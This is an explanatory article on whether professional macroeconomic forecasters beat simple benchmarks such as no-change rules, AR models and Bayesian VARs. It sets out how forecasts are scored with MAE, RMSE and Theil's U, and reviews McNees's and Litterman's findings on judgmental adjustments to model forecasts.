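# Do professional macroeconomic forecasters beat simple statistical benchmarks?

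## How are economic forecasts made, and what counts as a simple benchmark?

Macroeconomic forecasters predict economy-wide quantities such as output, inflation, unemployment and interest rates, usually for the next few quarters and seldom for more than about two years ahead. Companies use the forecasts to plan, governments to draw up budgets, and central banks to set interest rates. Most professional forecasters combine a statistical model with the latest data and their own judgment. Economists test whether this work improves accuracy by comparing the forecasters' errors with those of a benchmark, a simple mechanical forecast that anyone with the past data could produce in minutes. Diebold (1997), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, traces the dispute over whether it does to studies from the early 1970s, including Charles Nelson's in 1972, in which simple extrapolations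 often predicted the economy as well as the large models of the day.

### Who makes the forecasts

*On Short-Term Predictions of General Economic Conditions* (Zarnowitz, 1992) estimates that the United States had perhaps 200 to 250 regular producers of macroeconomic forecasts, at a time when the National Association of Business Economists had more than 3,300 members. Commercial services such as Wharton Econometric Forecasting Associates and Data Resources, Inc. ran large models and sold predictions of hundreds of variables to subscribers. Newsletters such as *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, published monthly since 1978, collect forecasts from many firms and print the average. Government departments and central banks also make forecasts, and international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund publish them for many countries.

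Researchers rely mainly on two sources because both have long public records. One is the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). Geoffrey Moore, then president of the American Statistical Association (ASA), proposed a quarterly survey, and the ASA ran it with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) from the end of 1968. Most respondents worked in corporate business and finance, but academics, officials and labor unions also took part, according to *Twenty-Two Years of the NBER-ASA Quarterly Economic Outlook Surveys* (Zarnowitz and Braun, 1992). More than 50 forecasters replied each quarter in the early years, but fewer than 20 did by 1988, and the sponsors stopped running the survey after the first quarter of 1990. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, a regional branch of the US central bank, revived it later that year and still runs it. The bank filled the one missing quarter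 by asking forecasters for printed copies of the predictions they had made at the time, according to *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore and Stark, 2019).

The survey's timing affects every comparison that uses it. Staff send out the questionnaire on the day the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's gross domestic product (GDP), and panelists have about ten days to reply, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Panelists forecast the current quarter and each of the next four. The staff publish individual answers without names, partly so that nobody is tempted to seek attention with an extreme forecast. The median or mean of the panel is the consensus forecast.

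The other source is the Federal Reserve Board, whose staff prepare a forecast before each of the eight yearly meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, the body that sets US interest rates. From 1964 to 2010 this forecast appeared in the Greenbook, named for its green cover. In June 2010 the staff merged the Greenbook with a companion volume on policy options and renamed it the Tealbook. The forecast reaches about two years ahead and, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets*, rests on an assumption about future monetary policy. The public can read it only after about five years, so studies of the Greenbook cannot cover the most recent years.

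### From a model to a published number

A forecaster replying to the SPF in mid-February already has the first estimate of fourth-quarter GDP. According to Stark (2010), *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, the forecaster has probably also seen January's interest rates and unemployment rate, but not January's industrial production, housing starts or consumer prices. These early data help with forecasting the current quarter. For later quarters, the forecaster depends more on a model, which uses past data and assumptions about such things as oil prices to project a path for each variable.

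Forecasters seldom publish a model's output unchanged. In *Econometric Models and the Monetary Policy Process* (1996), the Federal Reserve staff economists Reifschneider, Stockton and Wilcox classify forecasting methods by how much the analyst intervenes. An analyst who runs a large model exactly as estimated produces a mechanical forecast. Another may run the same model but shift some of its equations by amounts called add-factors. For example, if an equation has predicted 3% growth in consumer spending for three quarters and actual growth was 2.5% each time, the forecaster may subtract half a point from its next few predictions, on the view that whatever held spending back is still doing so. Any manual change to a model's output before publication is a judgmental adjustment. With the most intervention, an analyst may consult several models without building the forecast around any of them,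 which is how Reifschneider, Stockton and Wilcox classify the Greenbook.

Their main example is the recession of 1990–91, when banks had become unusually reluctant to lend, and households and firms were holding back on spending to repair their finances. The standard models, including the Board's own, had no term for these forces, so the staff adjusted their analysis by hand. Laurence Meyer, then a Federal Reserve governor, gave a similar account of the ordinary routine in *Economic Modeling* (Meyer 1997). In his description, specialists on each sector of the economy consult equations without being bound by them, and revise their figures together in rounds.

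In a later talk, *Fed Forecasting and the Role of Judgment*, Reifschneider (2007), one of the three staff economists, describes judgment as more than add-factors. To estimate near-term GDP, the staff add the spending figures they already have to projections for the rest. They compare that total with the estimate from a factor model, which summarizes many data series as a few common movements. Then they weigh the two informally, along with reports from businesses and their own sense of which data are reliable. Inflation forecasts involve another kind of judgment. After a surprisingly high reading, a standard model projects that the surprise will last as long as such surprises have lasted on average, whereas an analyst can look at which prices rose and may decide that this one will fade sooner.

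European forecasters also report combining models with judgment, but they more often give the model the main role. In ECB (2024), 41 institutions on the European Central Bank's (ECB) own panel described their methods. Most said their forecasts of inflation and GDP growth up to three years ahead were based on models, usually adjusted by judgment. The share relying essentially on a model alone was highest, at 24%, for inflation within the coming year. The previous round of questions, ECB (2019), found that 56% of respondents updated only the starting point of their forecast for the quarterly survey, while 31% reworked the whole path.

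A forecast's horizon is how far ahead the forecast period is. The current quarter counts as one quarter ahead because its data are not yet out, though Stark counts it as zero. A data vintage is the version of a statistic available on a given date. A real-time test gives the benchmark only the vintages that existed when the forecaster made the forecast.

### The benchmarks, from weakest to strongest

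The simplest benchmarks are naive forecasts, which have no parameters to estimate. A "no change" forecast sets the next value equal to the last one. A "same change" forecast sets the next growth rate equal to the last growth rate.

A forecast of no change is hard to beat for some series and easy to beat for others. If traders were confident that the yield on a long-term government bond would rise next month, for example, they would sell bonds today, and the yield would rise today. The current yield therefore already reflects most of what the market expects, and its next movement is close to unpredictable. Statisticians call a series whose changes are wholly unpredictable a random walk, and for a random walk no forecast has a smaller expected squared error than no change. Zarnowitz reports the common argument that financial series are largely random walks, though he doubts that it holds for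 the stock market over longer periods.

A no-change forecast is a weak benchmark for the level of GDP, because population and productivity push GDP upward in most years and the forecast assumes zero growth. On Zarnowitz's figures for 1969 to 1989, real gross national product (GNP, the forerunner of GDP as the main US measure of output) moved by an average of 3.2% a year, and nominal GNP, which includes inflation, by 8.4%. A no-change forecast would have missed by those amounts on average, and simply predicting the usual growth rate would have beaten it. Fildes and Stekler (1999), in *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, accept a no-change forecast as a minimum standard for real output, which sometimes falls, but ask for a same-change forecast where a series almost always rises.

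The label "no-change" can mislead, because Stark's no-change forecast of output carries forward last quarter's growth rate, which makes it a same-change forecast for the level of GDP. A weakness of this rule is that it uses one quarter's growth to predict the whole year ahead, even if that quarter was unusual, although quarterly growth in the United States has little persistence.

The historical average predicts the mean of past growth at every horizon, regardless of what happened last quarter. It suits a series that fluctuates around a stable mean. If the mean drifts, as average inflation did between the 1970s and the 1990s, the number of past years included can determine the result.

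An autoregressive (AR) model lies between these extremes. It predicts a series from a weighted combination of its own past values, with weights estimated from the data. The version with one past value, the AR(1), is

next growth = mean + φ × (latest growth − mean)

where φ (phi) measures how much of a departure from the mean survives into the next quarter. Set φ to 1 and the formula repeats the latest growth rate; set it to 0 and the formula gives the historical average. ARIMA models extend the idea by adding the effects of past random shocks and, for series with a trend, by working with changes in place of levels. The statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins set out a practical routine for building them in 1970. To keep his own AR benchmarks realistic, Stark re-estimates them every quarter on the latest 60 observations in the vintage of the day. He also builds a version that includes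 monthly data, since otherwise the panelists would have seen figures for the current quarter that the benchmark lacked.

A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each of several series from the past values of all of them, so that interest rates can help to predict output and output can help to predict inflation. Small VARs for output, prices and interest rates are a common forecasting tool, as Clark and McCracken (2006) observe. However, they have many coefficients. With three variables and four past quarters of each, every equation needs 12 weights and a constant, or 39 numbers in all, and 60 quarters of data give only imprecise estimates of them. Because of this, the Bayesian version (BVAR) pulls the estimates towards simple prior values, typically those implied by a random walk for each series, and lets the data move them only where the evidence is strong. Zarnowitz and Braun compared the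 survey panel's forecasts with those from both ARIMA models and BVARs.

This ranking reflects how much information each benchmark can use. A VAR may still do worse than a plain average in any particular decade, because each extra coefficient adds estimation error.

### Scoring a forecast

The error *e* is the outcome minus the forecast. With *n* forecasts, the usual summaries are:

MAE (mean absolute error) = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

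MSFE (mean squared forecast error) = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n

RMSE (root mean squared error) = √MSFE

Zarnowitz bases the choice between MAE and RMSE on how much errors harm the user. MAE is the right summary if a miss of two points does twice the harm of a miss of one. RMSE is right if large misses are much more serious than small ones, because squaring gives them extra weight. But that weighting also lets one unusual quarter dominate an RMSE, and economic data contain many such quarters.

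To compare a forecaster with a benchmark, divide:

error ratio = forecaster's error / benchmark's error

A ratio below 1 means that the forecaster wins. It matters which error goes in, since an RMSE ratio of 0.80 is the same result as an MSFE ratio of 0.64. Theil's U, which the Dutch economist Henri Theil introduced in the 1960s, is the RMSE ratio with no change as the benchmark:

U = √[ Σ(forecast − outcome)² / Σ(outcome − last known value)² ]

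The denominator contains the actual changes in the series, which are the errors of a no-change forecast. Fildes and Stekler note that a same-change forecast can replace the no-change forecast there.

Suppose that growth was 2.0% last quarter, at an annual rate, that its long-run mean is 2.5%, and that φ is 0.4. Growth starts half a percentage point below its mean, and 40% of the gap remains after each quarter. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, then to 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01, so the AR(1) predicts 2.30%, 2.42%, 2.47% and 2.49% for the next four quarters. The fourth prediction is almost the same as the historical average. The table compares these predictions, and those of two simpler benchmarks, with an invented forecaster's predictions and an invented outcome.

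| | Outcome | Forecaster | AR(1) | Same change | Historical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.30 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Quarter 2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.42 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Quarter 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.47 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Quarter 4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.49 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| MAE | | 0.375 | 0.459 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| RMSE | | 0.606 | 0.578 | 0.628 | 0.543 |
| Forecaster's MAE ratio | | | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
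| Forecaster's RMSE ratio | | | 1.05 | 0.96 | 1.12 |

The forecaster beats all three benchmarks on MAE, but beats only same change on RMSE, losing to the AR(1) and the historical average. The RMSE losses come from the third quarter, when the forecaster missed the slowdown by 1.2 points, slightly more than the AR(1) did, after coming much closer in the first quarter. Without the third quarter, the RMSE ratio against the AR(1) would be 0.27.

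Studies collect many forecasts made at the same horizon and score each horizon separately, rather than averaging over four horizons from a single starting date. Stark's main sample, for example, covers the 92 quarters from 1985 to 2007. Even so, a ratio somewhat below 1 can be luck. The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, calculates the difference between two forecasts' losses (such as their squared errors) in each period and checks whether the average difference is too far from zero to be explained by chance. It allows for errors in neighboring periods being similar, as they tend to be when forecasts several quarters ahead overlap.

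## What did McNees find when he compared judgmental forecasts with mechanical ones?

The dispute began with a large model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff built with economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Pennsylvania. Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, compared it with simple ARIMA equations. The equations were more accurate one quarter ahead, even though the large model was run as an ex post simulation. Such a simulation is run after the event and normally uses the true values of outside variables, such as government spending, that no forecaster could have known in advance.

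Nelson's result alarmed model builders because the large models were built to apply economic theory. Their equations tied investment to output and interest rates, for example, and the result suggested that this structure predicted less well than a variable's own past. Critics such as Robert Lucas and Christopher Sims also argued that a model could not contain much useful information if its owners had to correct it by hand before publishing its forecasts.

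Many model builders replied that nobody should use their models without "tender loving care". Clients bought forecasts that an economist had adjusted, but Nelson had tested a model without the adjustments, on a fairly small sample. His test therefore did not show whether the published forecasts beat simple equations. Nelson helped to answer that question by issuing regular forecasts from his own equations, starting in 1976.

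### Four services against three untouched models

Stephen McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared the published records in *Man vs. Model* (1990). He took four prominent services that adjusted their models: Data Resources (DRI), Wharton, and university groups at Georgia State and Michigan. He set them against three models whose owners published the output as it came:

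- Nelson's benchmark equations, known as BMARK, predict nominal GNP and the GNP deflator, a price index covering everything in GNP. Together the two forecasts imply one for real GNP.
- Robert Litterman's small BVAR came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.
- Ray Fair's model resembles the services' own, with equations drawn from economic theory. Fair has to supply assumptions about such things as fiscal policy, but then leaves the results alone.

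McNees calculated each service's RMSE, averaged the four figures and divided by the model's RMSE, so a ratio below 1 in the table means that the services' average RMSE was lower than the model's. An average of the four forecasts would have had an RMSE no higher than the services' average, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The ratios may therefore understate how accurate a consensus forecast would have been.

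| RMSE ratio, by quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Against BMARK, 1976–89** | | | | | |
| Real GNP | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Nominal GNP | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.90 | – | – |
| GNP deflator | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | – | – |
| **Against the BVAR, 1980–89** | | | | | |
| Real GNP | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
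| GNP deflator | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Business investment | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| **Against Fair's model, 1983–89** | | | | | |
| Real GNP | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.22 | 1.36 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| GNP deflator | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

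The services beat BMARK on every variable at every horizon. Across the three variables, the ratio averages 0.80 one quarter ahead and 0.91 four quarters ahead. BMARK had the largest error of the five forecasters in every comparison except the deflator a year ahead, where it roughly tied with two of the services.

These errors are for cumulative growth, from the start of the forecast to its end, so any advantage a service has in the first quarter carries through to its year-ahead result. McNees adds that BMARK forecast growth in individual quarters as accurately as the others did. This suggests that the services' advantage came largely from knowing more about the state of the economy when they made their forecasts.

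The next few years, 1986 to 1991, do not fit that explanation well. A 1992 article by McNees lists mean absolute errors (MAEs) for this period, including those of BMARK and five services that forecast in the first month of the quarter. For real GNP, the ratio of the services' average MAE to BMARK's was about 0.94 one quarter ahead (the current quarter) and 0.86 over four quarters. For nominal GNP, the ratios were about 1.03 and 0.79. In this shorter and calmer sample, the services had little or no advantage in the current quarter but a clear one over the year.

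### Litterman's model in the early 1980s

Litterman began publishing BVAR forecasts in May 1980. His model had six variables: real GNP, the GNP deflator, business investment, the Treasury bill rate, unemployment and the money supply. Each equation used the last six quarters of every variable, so with a constant it had 37 coefficients. As is usual in a BVAR, Litterman pulled the coefficients towards the values they would have in a random walk. He pulled harder on the coefficients for older data and for variables other than the one being forecast.

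The results looked odd to people used to commercial forecasts. The first forecast showed unemployment rising from 6.1% to above 11% by the end of 1982, while DRI, Wharton and Chase Econometrics expected a peak between 7.5% and 8.2%. Unemployment did pass 10% in late 1982. *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Litterman, 1986) suggests that commercial forecasters had reasons to keep their forecasts close together. A service whose model predicted 11% might publish 9%, because an extreme forecast that proved wrong would damage its credibility.

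He then compared five years of monthly BVAR forecasts, from the second quarter of 1980 to the first of 1985, with those of the three services. The ratio of the services' average RMSE to the BVAR's, which is above 1 when the BVAR is more accurate, is 0.88 for real GNP one quarter ahead, 1.39 at four quarters and 1.66 at five. For unemployment, it is 1.23 at four quarters and 1.50 at six. The services were more accurate on inflation. For the GNP deflator, the ratio is 0.73 at one quarter and 0.49 at four, so the BVAR's errors a year ahead were about twice as large as the services'.

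McNees compared the BVAR with commercial forecasts in two 1986 articles, *Forecasting accuracy of alternative techniques* and *The accuracy of two forecasting techniques*. According to Webb's *Forecasts of Inflation from VAR Models* (1994), McNees found the BVAR more accurate than six competitors on real GNP growth and unemployment at horizons of one to eight quarters. On inflation, the BVAR was typically the worst of the group, with errors often double those of the best forecaster.

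Five years is a short record, so Litterman tried to measure how much luck might have affected the results. He generated 100 artificial histories from his own estimated model, forecast each one, and recorded how much the RMSE varied between them. Relative to that variation, the BVAR's lead over the best service on real GNP was at most 1.6 standard errors, at six quarters. On the deflator, it trailed by more than two standard errors at every horizon and by as much as about 3.6. The evidence that the services were better at forecasting inflation was therefore much stronger than that for the BVAR being better at forecasting output.

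Litterman also counted how often each forecaster came closest to the outcome. The BVAR was closest in 34.8% of 1,604 forecasts, against 27.3% for DRI, the best of the services. This measure favors a forecaster whose forecasts differ from the others. When three services make similar forecasts, they split the wins if the outcome falls on their side, while the remaining forecaster gets every win if it falls on the other.

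The model's trouble with inflation had not shown up in an earlier test. In 1979 Litterman simulated a similar model's forecasts for 1976 to 1979, using only data available at the time of each forecast, and its inflation errors were smaller than those of DRI and Chase at every horizon he reported. He warned against ranking models by such simulations, because nobody can tell how much hindsight went into a model's design. When he began forecasting in real time, inflation was the variable the model forecast worst. Webb attributes this to changes in how the Federal Reserve conducted monetary policy, which altered the relationships the price equation was fitted to.

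### The reversal within the 1980s

By his 1990 article, McNees could evaluate the BVAR's forecasts over nearly the whole decade. On the deflator, the services' errors were 0.84 times the BVAR's one quarter ahead, 0.44 times at six quarters and 0.47 times at eight. On unemployment, the services were more accurate at short horizons but less accurate from four quarters on, and at seven quarters their errors were 42% larger than the BVAR's. The two were close on real GNP, with the services slightly less accurate at three to six quarters ahead and clearly more accurate only at eight.

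The whole-decade ratios for business investment appear to favor the services at every horizon. But when McNees split the sample, he found that the BVAR was the most accurate of the five forecasters by a sizable margin from 1980 to early 1985, and the least accurate by a sizable margin from then until 1989. The BVAR's relative accuracy also declined for real GNP. Most services' errors shrank greatly in the late 1980s, while the BVAR's errors at longer horizons grew somewhat.

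A user who chose a forecaster in 1985 based on the previous five years would have chosen badly. The Minneapolis Fed's forecast from that summer suggests what went wrong, although it comes from a larger BVAR (47 variables) than the one McNees scored. Litterman (1985) reported in *A Statistical Approach to Economic Forecasting* that this model forecast growth of 5.9% in 1986 and inflation above 5% by the end of that year. The model gave heavy weight to falling interest rates, rising share prices and faster money growth, which had usually preceded strong expansions. Litterman said that he would hardly change the forecast if he had to bet on it. Instead, output growth fell well below average and inflation dropped to its lowest rate in more than 20 years, as Roberds and Todd (1987) recorded in *Forecasting and Modeling the U.S. Economy in 1986-88*.

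The small BVAR also changed over the period. After its early failure on inflation, Litterman added three variables that he hoped would help. In 1986 he handed the model over to Christopher Sims, who changed it again in 1987. *A Nine Variable Probabilistic Macroeconomic Forecasting Model* (Sims 1989) describes a version whose coefficients can drift over time. The decline in the model's late-1980s record may therefore reflect the redesign as well as a change in the economy. The record declined despite a small advantage in timing, since the model's owners issued five of the later forecasts late enough in the quarter to use data that the services did not yet have.

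There were also fewer independent tests than forecasts. The 39 quarters from 1980 to 1989 contain fewer than five separate two-year periods, one of which included the severe recession of 1981–82. McNees published no significance tests for these ratios. A 36% loss on unemployment at six quarters could come mainly from one episode in which the BVAR was right and the services were wrong.

### Fair's model

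Fair's model used economic theory much as the services' models did, but Fair did not adjust its forecasts. The services' errors were 16% smaller on average across variables and horizons. They did best on the Treasury bill rate one quarter ahead, where their errors were 40% as large as those of Fair's model. McNees notes that interest rates are visible every day, while most models run on quarterly data. Looking up this month's rate takes little skill but gives a forecaster a large advantage in predicting this quarter's average.

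The services forecast real GNP less accurately than Fair's model at every horizon beyond the first quarter, and by eight quarters their errors were 36% larger. Georgia State's forecasts account for part of this gap. The other three services were about as accurate as Fair's model up to six quarters ahead and less accurate after that. This counts against the view that large models are useless without an expert's corrections, because a theory-based model beat the experts on the variable that matters most to many users. But the forecasts cover 1983 to 1989, when the United States had no recession, so they cannot show how Fair's model would have performed in a recession, when forecasts tend to be worst.

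### Results by variable: the *Wall Street Journal* panel

The 1990 article compared forecasters with statistical models, while McNees's 1992 article compared a larger group of forecasters with naive rules. The *Wall Street Journal* surveyed forecasters twice a year, and 68 people had answered at least once, though only three had taken part every time. Because forecasters who skipped a difficult period would look better than they were, McNees compared each person with a naive rule applied to the same periods. For interest rates and unemployment, the rule was to predict no change. For consumer prices and real GNP, it was to predict the same change as in the previous period. He had enough data for 12 forecasters on interest rates, from 1982 to 1991, and for 29 on the other variables, from 1986 to 1991.

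All 29 forecasters beat the rule on consumer prices over the next half-year, and 25 of them beat it by more than 20% over a full year. About two-thirds beat a forecast of no change in unemployment. On real GNP, two-thirds beat the same-change rule for the next half-year and all but one beat it for the full year, although the half-year result depends on exactly which past growth rate the rule uses.

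None of the 12 forecasters predicted the long-term interest rate half a year ahead as well as a forecast of no change, and ten had errors more than 20% larger. For short-term rates, only one forecaster beat the no-change forecast at each of the two horizons, a different one each time, and neither did so by more than 5%. McNees attributes this to the profit that traders can make from any real knowledge of a market price. He also found that forecasts of the change in business inventories, which is not a traded price, were often worse than a no-change forecast.

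The four services had beaten both the BVAR and Fair's model on the Treasury bill rate at every horizon, yet the *Journal*'s forecasters, who were of the same general kind, did worse than a no-change forecast. The most likely explanation is that the models forecast interest rates poorly. Webb's simulations for 1977 to 1990 support this, since his BVAR did worse than no change on the same rate. The services' lead over the models therefore does not show that they would have beaten a no-change forecast.

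The consumer price result also deserves somewhat less weight, because the same-change rule was a weak benchmark in these years. Oil prices jumped after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the rule extended that half-year's inflation into 1991. Anyone who expected oil prices to stop rising would have done better. Nearly all the panel's members could foresee that, but beating the rule this way is a lower standard than beating a model that discounts unusual readings.

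### The Michigan record since 1953

The longest consistent record that McNees found belongs to the University of Michigan's Research Seminar in Quantitative Economics, one of the four forecasting services he studied. Every November since 1952, its staff had forecast real GNP growth for the following year. McNees compared these forecasts with a rule that predicts the average growth rate of the previous four years, which is harder to beat than repeating the latest year's growth.

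| Period | MAE, in percentage points | MAE ratio to four-year average | RMSE as a share of growth's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 2.1 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 1960s | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 1970s | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 1980s | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 1953–91 | 1.3 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Over the whole period Michigan's errors were about half the size of the rule's, and its advantage was greater after 1970 than before. The last column shows the standard deviation of actual growth, which is the RMSE of a forecast that every year's growth will equal the period's average. No real forecaster could have known that average in advance. Michigan still beat this benchmark in every decade, though only slightly in the 1950s, when it badly underestimated growth in the first years of expansions.

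Part of the margin comes from timing. By November, Michigan's staff had official data for most of the current year and could tell whether the economy was booming or in recession, while a four-year average contains almost no information about that. If growth means the change from one year's average output to the next, some of it is already settled before the new year begins, because a strong finish to the old year raises the starting point. The comparison shows that the Michigan staff made good use of recent data, but not that they would have beaten a time-series model given the same data.

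The improvement was also uneven. McNees notes that in 1990 and 1991, around the recession, Michigan's errors were nearly double their average for the 1980s. He cautions that part of the general improvement in forecasting during the 1980s was luck, since the economy went 92 months without a turning point.

### What a comparison between different models can show

McNees concluded in 1990 that adjusted forecasts were usually the most accurate, with exceptions at longer horizons. He did not attribute this accuracy to the adjustments alone. DRI differed from BMARK in its equations, the monthly data its staff could consult, and the adjustments they made by hand. A ratio of 0.80 measures the combined effect of all three differences. With a better model, DRI could have a ratio below 1 even if every adjustment made its forecasts worse.

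The mechanical forecasts also involve judgment. Litterman chose which variables to include and how tightly to constrain the coefficients, and he changed the list of variables when the inflation forecasts went wrong. Fair supplied his own assumptions about government policy. McNees treats such models as the closest available approximation to forecasting without judgment.

This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to pay for a forecast, because the buyer receives the published version. Its record against BMARK is a fair test of whether it is worth more than a few equations on a computer. That record also does not contradict Nelson's finding, because he tested an unadjusted model and McNees tested adjusted forecasts. Both findings could hold if adjustments contributed most of the accuracy, as Litterman believed. He thought a commercial service's record depended more on the person making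 the forecast than on the model, and might change when staff left.

Testing that belief requires two forecasts from the same model on the same date, one before the forecaster's changes and one after. Forecasting services almost never published the unadjusted one. McNees persuaded four forecasting organizations to give him both and used them in the second half of his 1990 article.

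## Does a forecaster's judgment improve the forecaster's own model?

In McNees's second test, the mechanical and published forecasts came from the same model on the same date, so any difference in accuracy must come from the forecaster's adjustments. Earlier work gave him little basis for predicting the result. Psychologists had collected many examples of experts whose intuition made predictions worse. Economists tended to believe that adjustments supplied most of a model's accuracy, but much of their evidence was about two decades old and came from a few models unlike those of 1990.

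The four organizations that gave McNees both figures were not the same group as the four services in his other comparisons, and he identified them only by number. Their mechanical forecasts already included one routine correction, a fixed rule for carrying an equation's recent errors into the forecast period. Because the staff did not vary the rule over time, McNees treated it as part of the model and counted only the forecaster's changes beyond it as judgment.

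### Which forecasts improved

McNees examined 841 one-quarter-ahead forecasts of 21 variables. The forecasters' adjustments made 62% of them more accurate. The share ranged from 55% for the fourth forecaster to 68% for the first.

| Share of forecasts that adjustment improved (%), by quarters ahead | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term interest rates | 90 | 77 | 60 |
| Long-term interest rates | 78 | 78 | 76 |
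| Consumer prices | 76 | 72 | 61 |
| Corporate profits | 74 | 56 | 75 |
| Exports | 63 | 47 | 30 |
| Unemployment rate | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| GNP deflator | 59 | 72 | 85 |
| Real GNP | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Change in business inventories | 46 | 40 | 48 |
| Imports | 36 | 28 | 44 |
| All 21 variables | 62 | 57 | 58 |
| Forecaster-variable pairs with a lower RMSE after adjustment, out of 71 | 54 | 48 | 45 |

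The last row is a check on whether adjustments often helped a little but occasionally did great harm. A forecaster-variable pair is one organization's record on one variable, and adjustment lowered the RMSE in about three-quarters of the pairs one quarter ahead. McNees published these counts without the size of the reductions, so his test gives no error ratio for judgment.

Adjustment improved forecasts of short-term interest rates most often, probably again because forecasters could look up the current rate. Several of the other variables whose forecasts improved most also have monthly figures. Forecasters had little reliable data on imports and inventories when they made their forecasts, and their adjustments usually made those forecasts worse. But timely data do not explain every result, since adjustment helped with corporate profits, which the government reports late, and hardly helped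 with the money stock, although preliminary figures came out weekly.

The adjustments did little to improve forecasts of real GNP. They lowered the RMSE for three of the four forecasters one quarter ahead, but for only one at four and eight quarters. But for the GNP deflator, the gains from adjustment grew with the horizon. McNees concluded that forecasters could keep a model's long-run inflation forecast from going wrong but could not do the same for exports.

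The decline at longer horizons came entirely from two of the forecasters. The first forecaster's adjustments improved 68% of forecasts one quarter ahead but only 33% of those eight quarters ahead. The second and fourth forecasters did about as well at long horizons as at short ones. McNees suggested that some forecasters care more about the next quarter because their clients trade securities or judge them by the latest forecast.

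### Too much adjustment or too little?

A forecaster can improve on a model and still change it by the wrong amount. To measure this, McNees defined a ratio, J:

J = (published forecast − mechanical forecast) / (outcome − mechanical forecast) = adjustment / mechanical error

The published error is the mechanical error minus the adjustment. Since the adjustment equals J times the mechanical error,

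published error = (1 − J) × mechanical error

The published forecast is perfect when J is 1, and it beats the mechanical forecast whenever J is between 0 and 2.

Suppose a model predicts growth of 2.0% and the outcome is 3.0%, so the mechanical error is 1.0 point. The table gives an example for each range of J and the share of the 841 forecasts that fell in that range.

| Range of J | Example: published forecast | J | Error left | Effect | Share of forecasts |
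|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 1.3 | Wrong direction | 26% |
| 0 to 1 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Right direction, too small | 46% |
| 1 to 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Too large, but still helpful | 17% |
| Above 2 | 4.4 | 2.4 | −1.4 | So large that it did harm | 11% |

McNees called an adjustment "too timid" when J was between 0 and 1. In all other cases a smaller adjustment would have been better, and McNees called these adjustments "too aggressive". They made up 54% of the total.

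The natural comparison for this figure is 50%. If a forecaster adjusts by exactly the right amount on average, the mechanical error left after an adjustment is equally likely to have the same sign as the adjustment or the opposite sign. When the signs match, the adjustment was too small and J lies between 0 and 1; otherwise J lies outside that range and the adjustment counts as too aggressive. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore look too aggressive half the time, and 54% is only slightly more. The aggressive group also includes every adjustment in the wrong direction. Among adjustments in the right direction, 62% were too small.

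An adjustment can be excessive and still improve a forecast, so the share of improved forecasts and the share of excessive adjustments need separate attention. The first forecaster had the highest share of improvements one quarter ahead, 68%, and also the highest share of excessive adjustments, 63%. About three in ten of this forecaster's adjustments overshot the outcome but still left the forecast closer to it than the model's.

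### The best weight on an adjustment

J treats a tiny adjustment and a huge one alike, and it can become enormous when the model happens to be almost exactly right. McNees therefore also asked what fixed fraction of each adjustment a forecaster should have kept. For each forecaster and variable he looked for the weight W that minimizes the sum of

(mechanical forecast + W × adjustment − outcome)²

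Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W = Σ(adjustment × mechanical error) / Σ(adjustment²)

which is the slope from a regression of the mechanical error on the adjustment, without a constant. A weight of 1 means that the forecaster adjusted by the right amount on average. Below 1, smaller adjustments would have been better, and a negative weight means that the forecaster should have done the reverse.

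Suppose a forecaster adjusted a model's growth forecasts by +1.0, +0.5 and −0.5 points over three quarters, and the model's own errors were +0.6, +0.5 and +0.1. Multiplying each adjustment by the model's error and adding the results gives 0.80. The squared adjustments add up to 1.50, so W, the ratio of the two, is 0.53. The squared errors add up to 0.62 for the model alone and 0.52 for the published forecasts, so judgment helped. If the forecaster had made only 53% of each adjustment, the squared errors would have added up to 0.19.

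The published forecast has a smaller squared error than the mechanical one exactly when W exceeds one-half, so W was above one-half in the 54 of McNees's pairs where adjustment lowered the RMSE. Van Dijk and Franses (2019), in *Combining expert-adjusted forecasts*, state the same condition for unbiased forecasts in terms of a correlation. An adjustment reduces the squared error only if its correlation with the model's error is greater than half the ratio of the adjustment's standard deviation to the error's.

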